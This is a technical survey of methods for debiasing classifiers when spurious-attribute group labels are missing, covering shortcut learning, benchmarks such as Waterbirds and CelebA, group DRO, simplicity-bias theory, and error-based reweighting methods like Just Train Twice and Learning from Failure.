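# Debiasing without group labels: upweighting bias-conflicting samples, clustering pseudo-attributes and pruning biased neurons

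## Shortcuts, groups and missing labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or comments, into a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on samples labeled with the correct class. Training data often contain a second feature that correlates with the label but isn't what the label is about. For example, most photographs of waterbirds also show water. A classifier can come to depend on that second feature, and it then fails on the few samples where the feature and the label don't match. Debiasing methods try to remove this dependence. The best-established ones need somebody to mark the second feature on every training sample. Since about 2020, researchers have been developing methods that don't need these marks and try to recover the missing information from the classifier itself.

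Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training samples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ measures the prediction error. Every sample has the same weight, so using a feature that gives the right answer on 95% of samples removes most of the average loss. Nothing in the formula distinguishes that feature from the one the developer intended the model to use.

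Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In their toy example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by location, so it does very well on new images with the same layout but performs at chance once the shapes move. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal the shortcut, because location and shape predict the same labels there. For the same reason, nothing in the training images identifies shape as the intended feature.

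In work on group labels, "shortcut" usually means the feature behind such a rule, also called the *spurious attribute*. The *core feature* is the one the classifier should use. The vocabulary varies a good deal. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list about five research communities that work on this problem under different names and mostly cite their own members.

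### The Waterbirds example

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset that nearly every later paper uses. The researchers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using oceans or lakes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forests for land. The classifier labels each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background is the shortcut, and it matches the bird's type in 95% of training images.

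A *group* consists of all samples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, with these sizes in the training set:

| Group | Training images | Share | A rule that looks only at the background is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
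| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

The counts come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the same four numbers with landbirds and waterbirds swapped, so the 56 images there are landbirds on water. The background rule is right on 4,555 of 4,795 images (95.0%), but on none of the 56 waterbirds on land.

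Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) named the two sides of this split in *Learning from Failure*. A sample is *bias-aligned* if the shortcut alone would classify it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* otherwise. The *alignment rate* is the share of samples that are bias-aligned. The Waterbirds training set has 240 bias-conflicting images and an alignment rate of 95%.

Average accuracy on data with the same proportions hides the problem, so researchers report two other numbers. *Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest. *Unbiased accuracy* is the plain average of the group accuracies, with each group counting equally however small it is:

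$$\text{worst-group} = \min_{g}\,\text{Acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{unbiased} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_g$$

The background rule gets 95% average accuracy, 50% unbiased accuracy and 0% accuracy on its worst group. Real networks do better on the worst group because they also learn some of the core feature. Using ERM with standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group.

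Worst-group accuracy is still the usual measure, for instance in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025). It is noisy because the worst group tends to be the smallest. In CelebA, the portrait dataset described below, the worst group has 180 test images, and Sagawa and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one of their scores on it. Differences of two or three points between methods on that dataset are therefore not very reliable.

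### The other test data

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to tell blond hair from any other colour, and the shortcut is gender, because the training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Seo, Lee and Han (2021) report in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* that an ERM model scores 95.70% overall, 80.42% unbiased and 41.02% on the worst group.

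The shortcut in CelebA differs from the one in Waterbirds. Predicting "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right on only 55% of the training images, because 71,629 of the women are not blond. Gender nearly determines the label only for men, 98% of whom are not blond. The term "bias-conflicting" therefore fits CelebA rather loosely. Its definition includes the non-blond women, but they are the largest group in the dataset, and an ERM model has little trouble with them.

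Two synthetic datasets let researchers set the alignment rate. In Colored MNIST, most images of a handwritten digit have the colour assigned to that digit, and a few have another digit's colour. Corrupted CIFAR-10 does the same with small photographs of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of image damage, such as frost or pixelation. *Learning from Failure* uses alignment rates of 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5% for both. For Colored MNIST at 99.5%, *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) lists 54,751 bias-aligned digits and only 249 bias-conflicting ones. Papers usually report unbiased accuracy on these two datasets, and a classifier that used only colour would score 10%. The lists of image damage differ between papers (*Learning from Failure* alone has two), so results on "Corrupted CIFAR-10" do not always refer to the same data.

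The remaining two datasets are text. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to predict whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, but only about 7% of all pairs contain a negation word.

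CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity such as "Muslim" or "female". One version of the dataset combines eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and has four groups, while another keeps them separate and has 16 overlapping groups. Accuracies on the two versions should not be compared, and LaBonte and colleagues decline to do so.

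The shortcut in both text datasets is much weaker than the background in Waterbirds. In the four-group CivilComments, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the others, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would be much more accurate than one that predicted toxicity from identity mentions. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the kind of imbalance in each benchmark and classified both text datasets as having attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are much rarer than others, rather than spurious correlation. A method that relies on detecting a strong shortcut may have little to detect in either dataset.

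All six benchmarks are also built around one shortcut or one family of shortcuts, unlike UrbanCars and Multi-Color MNIST, which each contain two.

### Group DRO, the reference when labels exist

If every training sample carries a group label, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

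where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training samples of group $g$ alone. The 56 waterbirds on land now matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, and more whenever their loss is higher.

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights sum to one. At each step it draws a sample, raises the weight of that sample's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights, so groups whose loss stays high gain weight over time. It then takes a gradient step on the sample, multiplied by $q_g$. Sagawa and colleagues report that this takes less than 5% more time than normal training.

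The worst-group objective is not enough on its own, because a large network can fit every training sample perfectly, which leaves every group's loss near zero and nothing for the objective to correct. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ERM both ended at 41.1% worst-group test accuracy. Group DRO did better only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. In their final comparison, with both methods tuned, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy over ERM from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was between one and four points lower.

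Methods without group labels try to approach these figures, though they can beat group DRO on unbiased accuracy because it aims at the worst group. The ERM baseline is a less reliable reference. On Waterbirds, it ranges from the 60.0% above to 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues, who searched over many more training settings, so gains over ERM are hard to compare across papers.

Another experiment in the group DRO paper bears on whether guessed labels could work. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, well below the 86.7% with the true attribute but about twice that of ERM under the same penalty. So the labels do not have to be perfect, though in this case a person chose the substitute, and lipstick is a very good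 proxy for gender.

### Three settings that go by one name

"Without group labels" can mean quite different things. Yang and colleagues separate three settings according to where the labels are available.

In the first, the training set has them (and the validation set too). This is where group DRO belongs.

In the second setting, only the validation set has group labels. This is a smaller set of samples that developers hold back from training and use to choose settings such as the learning rate or the stopping point. Many methods advertised as training without group labels belong here. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) says so openly and reports that its results depend heavily on the validation labels. These labels can also shape the model's parameters. Deep feature reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining, keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits the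 final linear classifier on group-balanced data. LaBonte and colleagues point out that the original version takes this data from half of the validation set.

In the third setting, the developer has class labels but no group labels at all. Yang and colleagues call this setting the hardest and most realistic. Any algorithm that needs groups has to treat each class as one group.

Waterbirds falls between the last two settings. Its validation set contains as many landbirds on water as on land, and likewise for waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues wanted stable tuning. Tuning for plain accuracy on that set therefore uses group information even if the group labels are ignored. A developer with a new problem would normally split the validation set off from the skewed training data, so it would not be balanced in this way.

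### Why nobody has the labels

Group labels are often missing because they are expensive to collect. For CivilComments, an annotator has to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions. Nam and colleagues add that annotators must understand the bias, which rules out the cheapest labour. LaBonte and colleagues note that privacy can also prevent labelling when the attribute is something like religion or ethnicity.

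More fundamentally, the developer may not know what to label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Nobody designing an annotation scheme beforehand would have thought to label metal tokens. Seo and colleagues note more generally that identifying spurious attributes takes a thorough analysis of both model and data. A bigger annotation budget does not solve this problem. Neither does a small labelled validation set, because, as Liu and colleagues concede, whoever labels it must already be aware of the shortcut.

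In 2026, Delzer and Bender still found that dependence on group labels kept many correction methods from being used in practice. They also found that validation sets with the same skew as the training data had too few minority samples for reliable tuning.

Each of the six benchmarks has group labels because someone already knew the shortcut or put it in the data. Researchers can hide the labels from a method during training and then use them for scoring, which simulates missing labels fairly well. This simulates an unknown shortcut less well, because the people who designed and tuned the method knew what it was supposed to find.

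Researchers have looked for the missing information in a model's errors, its feature space and its individual neurons. Liu and colleagues train a first model briefly and treat the training samples it misclassifies as likely to be bias-conflicting. Seo and colleagues cluster the samples of each class in the feature space, the internal representation from which the last layer makes its decision, and use the clusters in place of the unknown attribute. *NeuronTune* (2025) searches a trained network for the dimensions of that representation through which spurious attributes contribute most to wrong predictions, and then reduces their influence.

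## Why a model's early errors can reveal a shortcut

Methods that look for the missing group labels in a model's errors rest on an argument with three premises:

1. The shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.
2. Early in training, a model therefore relies mostly on the shortcut.
3. The samples it gets wrong at that stage are therefore mostly bias-conflicting.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because inputs and class labels alone do not determine the groups. But any of the three premises can be false for a particular dataset and model.

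### One set of images, two tasks

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam and colleagues tested the first premise by swapping the roles of the two features. On Colored MNIST, a network can learn to name the digit, with colour as the possible shortcut, or to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut. The correlation between the two is the same either way. The table gives the unbiased accuracy of networks trained on biased data, with an alignment rate of 99%, and of networks trained on data without the correlation:

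| Dataset | Feature to predict | Correlated feature | Unbiased training data | Biased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 96.41% | 50.34% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Image damage | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Image damage | Object | 99.62% | 98.34% |

Training on data in which colour and digit are strongly correlated nearly halves a network's accuracy at recognising digits but barely lowers its accuracy at recognising colours. A strong correlation is therefore not enough to make a network fail. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on unbiased data, and *benign* if it doesn't. They conclude that a bias is malignant when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separately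 measure how easy each feature is to learn, so its results can't be used to predict which biases will be malignant on new data.

Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples. Under a malignant bias, the loss on aligned samples quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting samples first rises and only starts to fall once the aligned samples are nearly fitted. The gap is widest early in training. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. Nam and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks fit common patterns before they memorize samples with random labels. This also means that mislabeled samples will be among those the network fits late.

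The rise in loss on the conflicting samples is important because it means that whatever the network is learning from the aligned samples makes it worse on the conflicting ones. If the conflicting samples were merely slower to learn, their loss would fall, but more slowly. *Learning from Failure* uses this gap between the two groups by giving more weight to samples on which a deliberately biased network has a high loss.

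### A two-feature example

A linear model with two weights can reproduce both outcomes. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $x_c$ always equals $y$. The shortcut $x_s$ equals $ay$ on 95% of samples and $-ay$ on the other 5%, so $a$ is the size of the shortcut relative to the core feature. The model predicts the sign of $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$. It trains on the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = y(w_c x_c + w_s x_s)$ is positive when the prediction is right.

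Both weights start at zero. One gradient step of size $\eta$ sets each weight to $\eta/2$ times the average of $y$ times its feature:

$$w_c = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot 1 \qquad\qquad w_s = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(0.95a - 0.05a) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot 0.9a$$

The margins after this step are

$$m_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(1 + 0.9a^2) \qquad\qquad m_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(1 - 0.9a^2)$$

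The size $a$ is squared because a larger feature gets a larger weight and is then multiplied by that weight. The model misclassifies the conflicting samples only if $0.9a^2 > 1$, so $a$ must exceed about 1.05.

With $a = 3$, the margins are 9.1 for aligned samples and −7.1 for conflicting ones, in units of $\eta/2$. The model gets every aligned sample right and every conflicting sample wrong, so its errors are exactly the 5% of samples that a debiasing method is meant to find. But the core feature is right on every sample, so its weight keeps growing, and with steps of size 0.1 the model classifies the conflicting samples correctly after a little over 200 steps.

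With $a = 1$, the margins are 1.9 and 0.1. The model makes no errors and never will, because the margin on conflicting samples only grows from there. A method that collects misclassified samples therefore finds none, even though the shortcut's weight after the first step is 90% of the core feature's. The conflicting samples still have the higher loss, so a method that uses the size of the loss still has some signal for identifying them.

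Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a general version of this condition. They write $\alpha$ for the alignment rate and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ for the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. Early in training, the loss on conflicting samples rises above its starting value and the loss on aligned samples falls below it if

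$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

In the example, $\beta^s = a^2$, $\beta^c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.95$. Because of the factor $2\alpha - 1$, a weaker correlation requires a larger shortcut. The shortcut's size would have to exceed 1.41 at an alignment rate of 75%, and 2.24 at 60%.

The proof assumes that the network splits into two separate parts, one for each feature, and that a linear approximation describes its training (the "neural tangent kernel", which is accurate for extremely wide networks). In a second version, the strength of each feature varies from sample to sample. The network can then classify some conflicting samples correctly from the start, those with a faint shortcut or an unusually clear core feature. An error set would miss, for example, a photo of a waterbird on land in which the background is barely visible, although the shortcut also harms such samples least.

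Fazla and Hashemi tested whether a network learns the birds or the backgrounds first in Waterbirds. While training a ResNet-50, a common image network, on the full images, they measured its output on the birds alone and the backgrounds alone, cut from the same training images. Its average output settled much sooner on the backgrounds than on the birds. They measured this only on landbirds on land, the largest group.

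### What makes a feature easy

In the example, "easy" just means "large". For real features, the usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple decision rules before, or instead of, complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary. A feature is simple if a single threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in several slabs along it, which requires several thresholds.

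They then trained networks on data where simple and complex features both predict the label perfectly. In one dataset, images in one class show a handwritten zero above a car, and images in the other show a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Replacing the vehicle with a random one did not change their outputs, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit. Shah and colleagues also prove that after a few training steps, a network with one hidden layer has larger weights on the simple feature than on the three-slab feature, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

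Another experiment is closer to the debiasing problem because its shortcut is imperfect, so some samples conflict with it. The simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while the complex features, each with seven slabs, always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95% test accuracy, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. When the simple feature was removed, they learned the complex features and reached 100%.

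The same networks had *training* accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9%. They had evidently memorized most of the samples on which the simple feature was no help, without learning the features that would have explained them. After full training, they made very few errors that a developer could inspect, but they still depended on the shortcut just as strongly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of spuriousity*, raise this as a general objection to error-based methods. A model that fits its training data completely makes no errors on it, so the developer has to stop training the identification model at the right time rather than use a fully trained one.

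Most of this evidence comes from constructed data, where the experimenter chooses the features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of earlier work in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### When the two phases overlap

A shortcut can be only somewhat easier than the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied such cases in *Complexity Matters*, using data built from strings of $+1$s and $-1$s. One part of each string determines the core feature, a separate part determines the shortcut, and the rest is noise. The researchers could set the complexity of each feature and the alignment rate independently.

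Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of function. A *parity* is the product of all its inputs. Changing any one of them flips the result, so a network gains nothing from learning only some of them. A *staircase* is a sum that starts with one input and adds a longer product at each step ($x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$), and the feature is the sign of this sum. A network can learn it one term at a time, starting with the shortest, and improve a little with each. They argue that staircases are closer to real data, where accuracy also tends to improve gradually.

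With a shortcut parity of 4 inputs, a core parity of 10 and an alignment rate of 90%, the network first followed the shortcut almost perfectly and learned the core feature much later. With staircases of 7 and 14 steps, it learned both features at the same time, so there may be no point in training when the shortcut alone explains its errors.

For parities, Qiu and colleagues calculate how strongly the first gradient step favours each feature. The shortcut's advantage is proportional to the alignment rate minus one half, and any parity's advantage shrinks exponentially with its number of inputs. This comparison has the same form as the condition in the two-feature example, except that a feature's strength now depends on its complexity.

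Their second calculation concerns the time after the network has learned the shortcut. Suppose it has settled on the best possible use of the shortcut, which is to give the answer that the shortcut suggests a probability equal to the alignment rate $\alpha$. The remaining error is then $1-\alpha$ on each aligned sample and $\alpha$ on each conflicting one. Weighted by how common the two kinds are, the signal left for the core feature is $\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha$. Without a shortcut it would be one half, so the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature by a factor of

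$$\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{1/2} = 4\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

This is 0.19 at an alignment rate of 95% and 0.02 at 99.5%. A strong correlation therefore helps an error-based method in two ways, because the network learns the shortcut sooner and the core feature later. In the experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature depended little on the alignment rate until the rate reached about 80%, and strongly above that.

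Qiu and colleagues then tested whether early models could find the minority samples. They used *Just Train Twice*, which collects the errors of a briefly trained model, and SPARE, which clusters an early model's outputs. Both methods did well on parities, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but badly on two harder datasets. One used staircases of 10 and 14 steps. The other stacked pictures as Shah and colleagues had done, but the core task was telling cats from dogs and the shortcut was whether the second picture showed a truck or a car. On both, the overlap between the inferred and the true minority (the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. Upweighting the inferred samples didn't improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the pictures.

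These shortcuts made the network worse at learning the core feature. When the researchers added the correlation, the network's score for that feature fell from 0.76 to 0.56 on the staircases and from 0.70 to 0.375 on the pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Learning from Failure* describes biases that hurt the model and leave a clear trace in its early losses, and biases that do neither. The hard datasets in *Complexity Matters* fall between the two, because their shortcuts lower accuracy substantially but leave no clear trace early in training. Qiu and colleagues think the popular benchmarks favour these methods because the benchmarks' shortcuts are much simpler than their core features.

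The tested methods also identified minorities poorly on the real datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. This is unsurprising because the shortcuts in those two are weak. They are also part of the text's meaning, so deleting a negation word from a sentence usually changes the correct label, while repainting a digit does not.

### How long the early phase lasts

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network through its whole training without the linear approximation. The core feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs. The label depends on whether the two agree, so neither input is informative alone. The shortcut is a third input that usually equals the label.

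In the first phase, the network's weights on both features grow exponentially and at similar rates, but the shortcut has a large head start because a single input correlates with the label. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals the third input, so it is wrong on conflicting samples. In the second phase, which takes up most of training, the aligned samples have such large margins that they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the core feature barely grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then tends to 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the exclusive-or if the shortcut were absent.

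The proof requires the share of conflicting samples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, the evidence consists of simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. If the share is large enough, some neurons learn the exclusive-or later in training while others keep the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues had earlier seen the same split between neurons, and with unlimited fresh data their networks eventually learned the core feature even at an alignment rate of 99%.

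An identification model can therefore be stopped too early as well as too late. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that *Just Train Twice* should not save its early model until the first phase ends, because before then the model's errors may have little to do with the shortcut. The theory gives the length of this phase only up to unknown constants, so a developer can't use it to choose an epoch.

Whether a network relies on a shortcut also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. A complex rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one, but if it predicts the labels better, each sample's label takes fewer bits to encode. The core feature therefore gives a shorter total description than the shortcut only when there are enough samples. In the paper's experiments on a partly synthetic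 benchmark, networks switched features in the order this calculation predicts.

Several recent results make the learning order look less like a fixed property of the data:

- **Optimizer.** *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common training algorithms on the kind of data that Qiu and colleagues designed. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied heavily on the simple shortcut, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, learned more of the core feature.
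- **Learning rate.** In an experiment on Colored MNIST, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that single large updates undid a neuron's growing use of colour. The proposed cause is errors on bias-conflicting samples.
- **Pretraining.** Qiu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on a large photo collection were much less sensitive to the shortcut in their stacked pictures. On Waterbirds, a network that started from random weights never learned the core feature at all.

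Pretraining probably matters most in practice, because almost everyone who trains on Waterbirds and CelebA starts from a pretrained network. Such a network may already represent birds quite well before fine-tuning, so which feature it uses first depends only partly on how simple the background is.

### What else is among the errors

A model that relies on the shortcut also misclassifies some aligned samples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 samples and an alignment rate of 95%, and an early model misclassifies all 50 conflicting samples and 5% of the 950 aligned ones. Its error set then has about 98 samples, nearly half of them aligned. The rarer the conflicting samples are, the larger the share of aligned samples in the error set.

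Early errors can cluster in one group even without a shortcut, so a cluster doesn't prove that the model has learned one. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can hurt one group more than another in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, simply because the model finds that group harder. Le and colleagues add that a misclassified sample may still have the spurious attribute.

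Researchers in language processing measured what such hard samples contain before most of this theory existed. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) used a criterion from Toneva and colleagues, which calls a training sample *forgettable* if the model classifies it correctly at some point and wrongly later, or never gets it right. They collected forgettable samples from deliberately weak models, including one that ignores word order, and compared these samples with the whole training set.

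In the full MultiNLI training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of the other pairs. Among the 63,390 samples that the model that ignores word order forgot, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so the correlation had disappeared. The forgotten samples therefore include a disproportionate share of pairs that go against the shortcut. But roughly nine in ten of them contain no such word, and many must be there because of other shortcuts or because they are difficult.

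The mixture was still useful. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on all of MultiNLI and then again on only the samples that a much weaker model had found forgettable. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words are a misleading clue. The second round of training raised HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs from 84.4% to 83.1%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen samples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Using BERT's own forgettable samples gave 68.9%, slightly less than using the weaker model's.

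Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the second premise by planting a shortcut. They appended a number to the second sentence in 30% of MultiNLI pairs. In most of these pairs, the number encoded the correct label. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test pairs where the number was always right and fell to almost 0% where it was always wrong. The pattern appeared even when the number was right in only 60% of the altered pairs, though less sharply than at 90%. This suggests that a model can pick up a shortcut early even from a weak correlation, if the feature is very easy to detect.

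An early copy of BERT was still a poor detector because it had little confidence in its predictions. With three classes, it gave most of them a probability of about 0.4. Utama and colleagues instead trained a copy for several epochs on a small random subset, 2,000 pairs in the planted-shortcut test. Once it had become confident in the shortcut, they applied it to the training samples outside that subset. The copy couldn't have memorized these samples, which avoids the problem of the empty error set. When they used its predictions to reduce the weight of samples that looked biased, HANS accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, compared with 69.2% for a detector built by hand for the known bias.

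## Upweighting the samples that a biased model gets wrong

The most direct way to use a biased model's errors is to give the misclassified samples more weight when training a second model. *Learning from Failure* (LfF) trains the two models side by side and recomputes the weights at every step. Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, finishes training the first model, collects its errors once, and then trains the second model with fixed weights. Most later methods in this family keep one of these designs but change how it finds or weights the samples.

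### Learning from Failure

LfF passes the same batches of samples through a deliberately biased network, which only supplies sample weights, and through the classifier that the developer keeps.

For a single sample, the standard cross-entropy loss (CE) is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The biased network uses the *generalized* cross-entropy loss (GCE) instead, which has an extra setting $q$ between 0 and 1:

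$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this turns into the standard loss. For larger $q$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

so every sample keeps a fraction $p^q$ of its usual gradient. Nam and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7, the value in an earlier paper that proposed the loss for training on noisy labels. An easy sample with $p = 0.95$ then keeps 96% of its gradient, and a hard one with $p = 0.05$ keeps 12%.

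A single hard sample still produces a larger gradient than a single easy one. Under the standard loss, the gradient on the correct label's score has magnitude $1-p$, which is 0.95 for the hard sample and 0.05 for the easy one, a ratio of 19 to 1. GCE reduces this ratio to about 2.4 to 1. At an alignment rate of 99%, there are 99 aligned samples for every conflicting one. If the aligned samples are easy and the conflicting ones are hard, the total gradient magnitude from the aligned samples is about 5 times that from the conflicting samples under the standard loss, and about 41 times under GCE. The conflicting samples therefore have very little influence on the biased network's training.

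GCE can only amplify a difference that already exists. With ten classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so all samples start with the same factor of 0.2. The factor grows first for the samples the network fits first, so LfF depends on the learning order described in the previous section. If something other than the shortcut makes samples easy to fit, GCE will amplify that instead.

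The second network trains on the standard loss, but LfF multiplies each sample's loss by a *relative difficulty* weight, which compares the losses of the biased network ($B$) and the debiased one ($D$):

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x) + \text{CE}_D(x)}$$

Suppose that early in training the second network gives every correct label a probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.69. The biased network gives the correct label 0.95 on an aligned sample (a loss of 0.05) and 0.05 on a conflicting one (a loss of 3.00). The weights are

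$$W_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.69} = 0.07 \qquad\qquad W_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{3.00}{3.00+0.69} = 0.81$$

The conflicting sample counts about 12 times as much as the aligned one. When 99% of samples are aligned, this raises the conflicting samples' share of the total weight from 1% to 11%. But the correction weakens later. Once the second network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the weights are 0.33 for the aligned sample and 0.97 for the conflicting one, and the conflicting samples' share falls to 3%.

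The table shows unbiased accuracy at the four alignment rates for plain training (ERM), LfF and group DRO. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 figures are for the first of the paper's two sets of image corruptions.

| Dataset | Alignment rate | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
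| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

LfF beat group DRO in all eight rows, although group DRO had the true colour and damage labels. Besides its focus on the worst group, group DRO probably suffered from having very small groups. Ten digits in ten colours make 100 groups, and at an alignment rate of 99.5%, only about 300 of the 60,000 training images are conflicting, or roughly three for each of the 90 mismatched groups. LfF is still far from solving the problem. At an alignment rate of 99%, it was 22 points below a network trained on uncorrelated data in the Colored MNIST test, and 39 points below in the Corrupted CIFAR-10 test.

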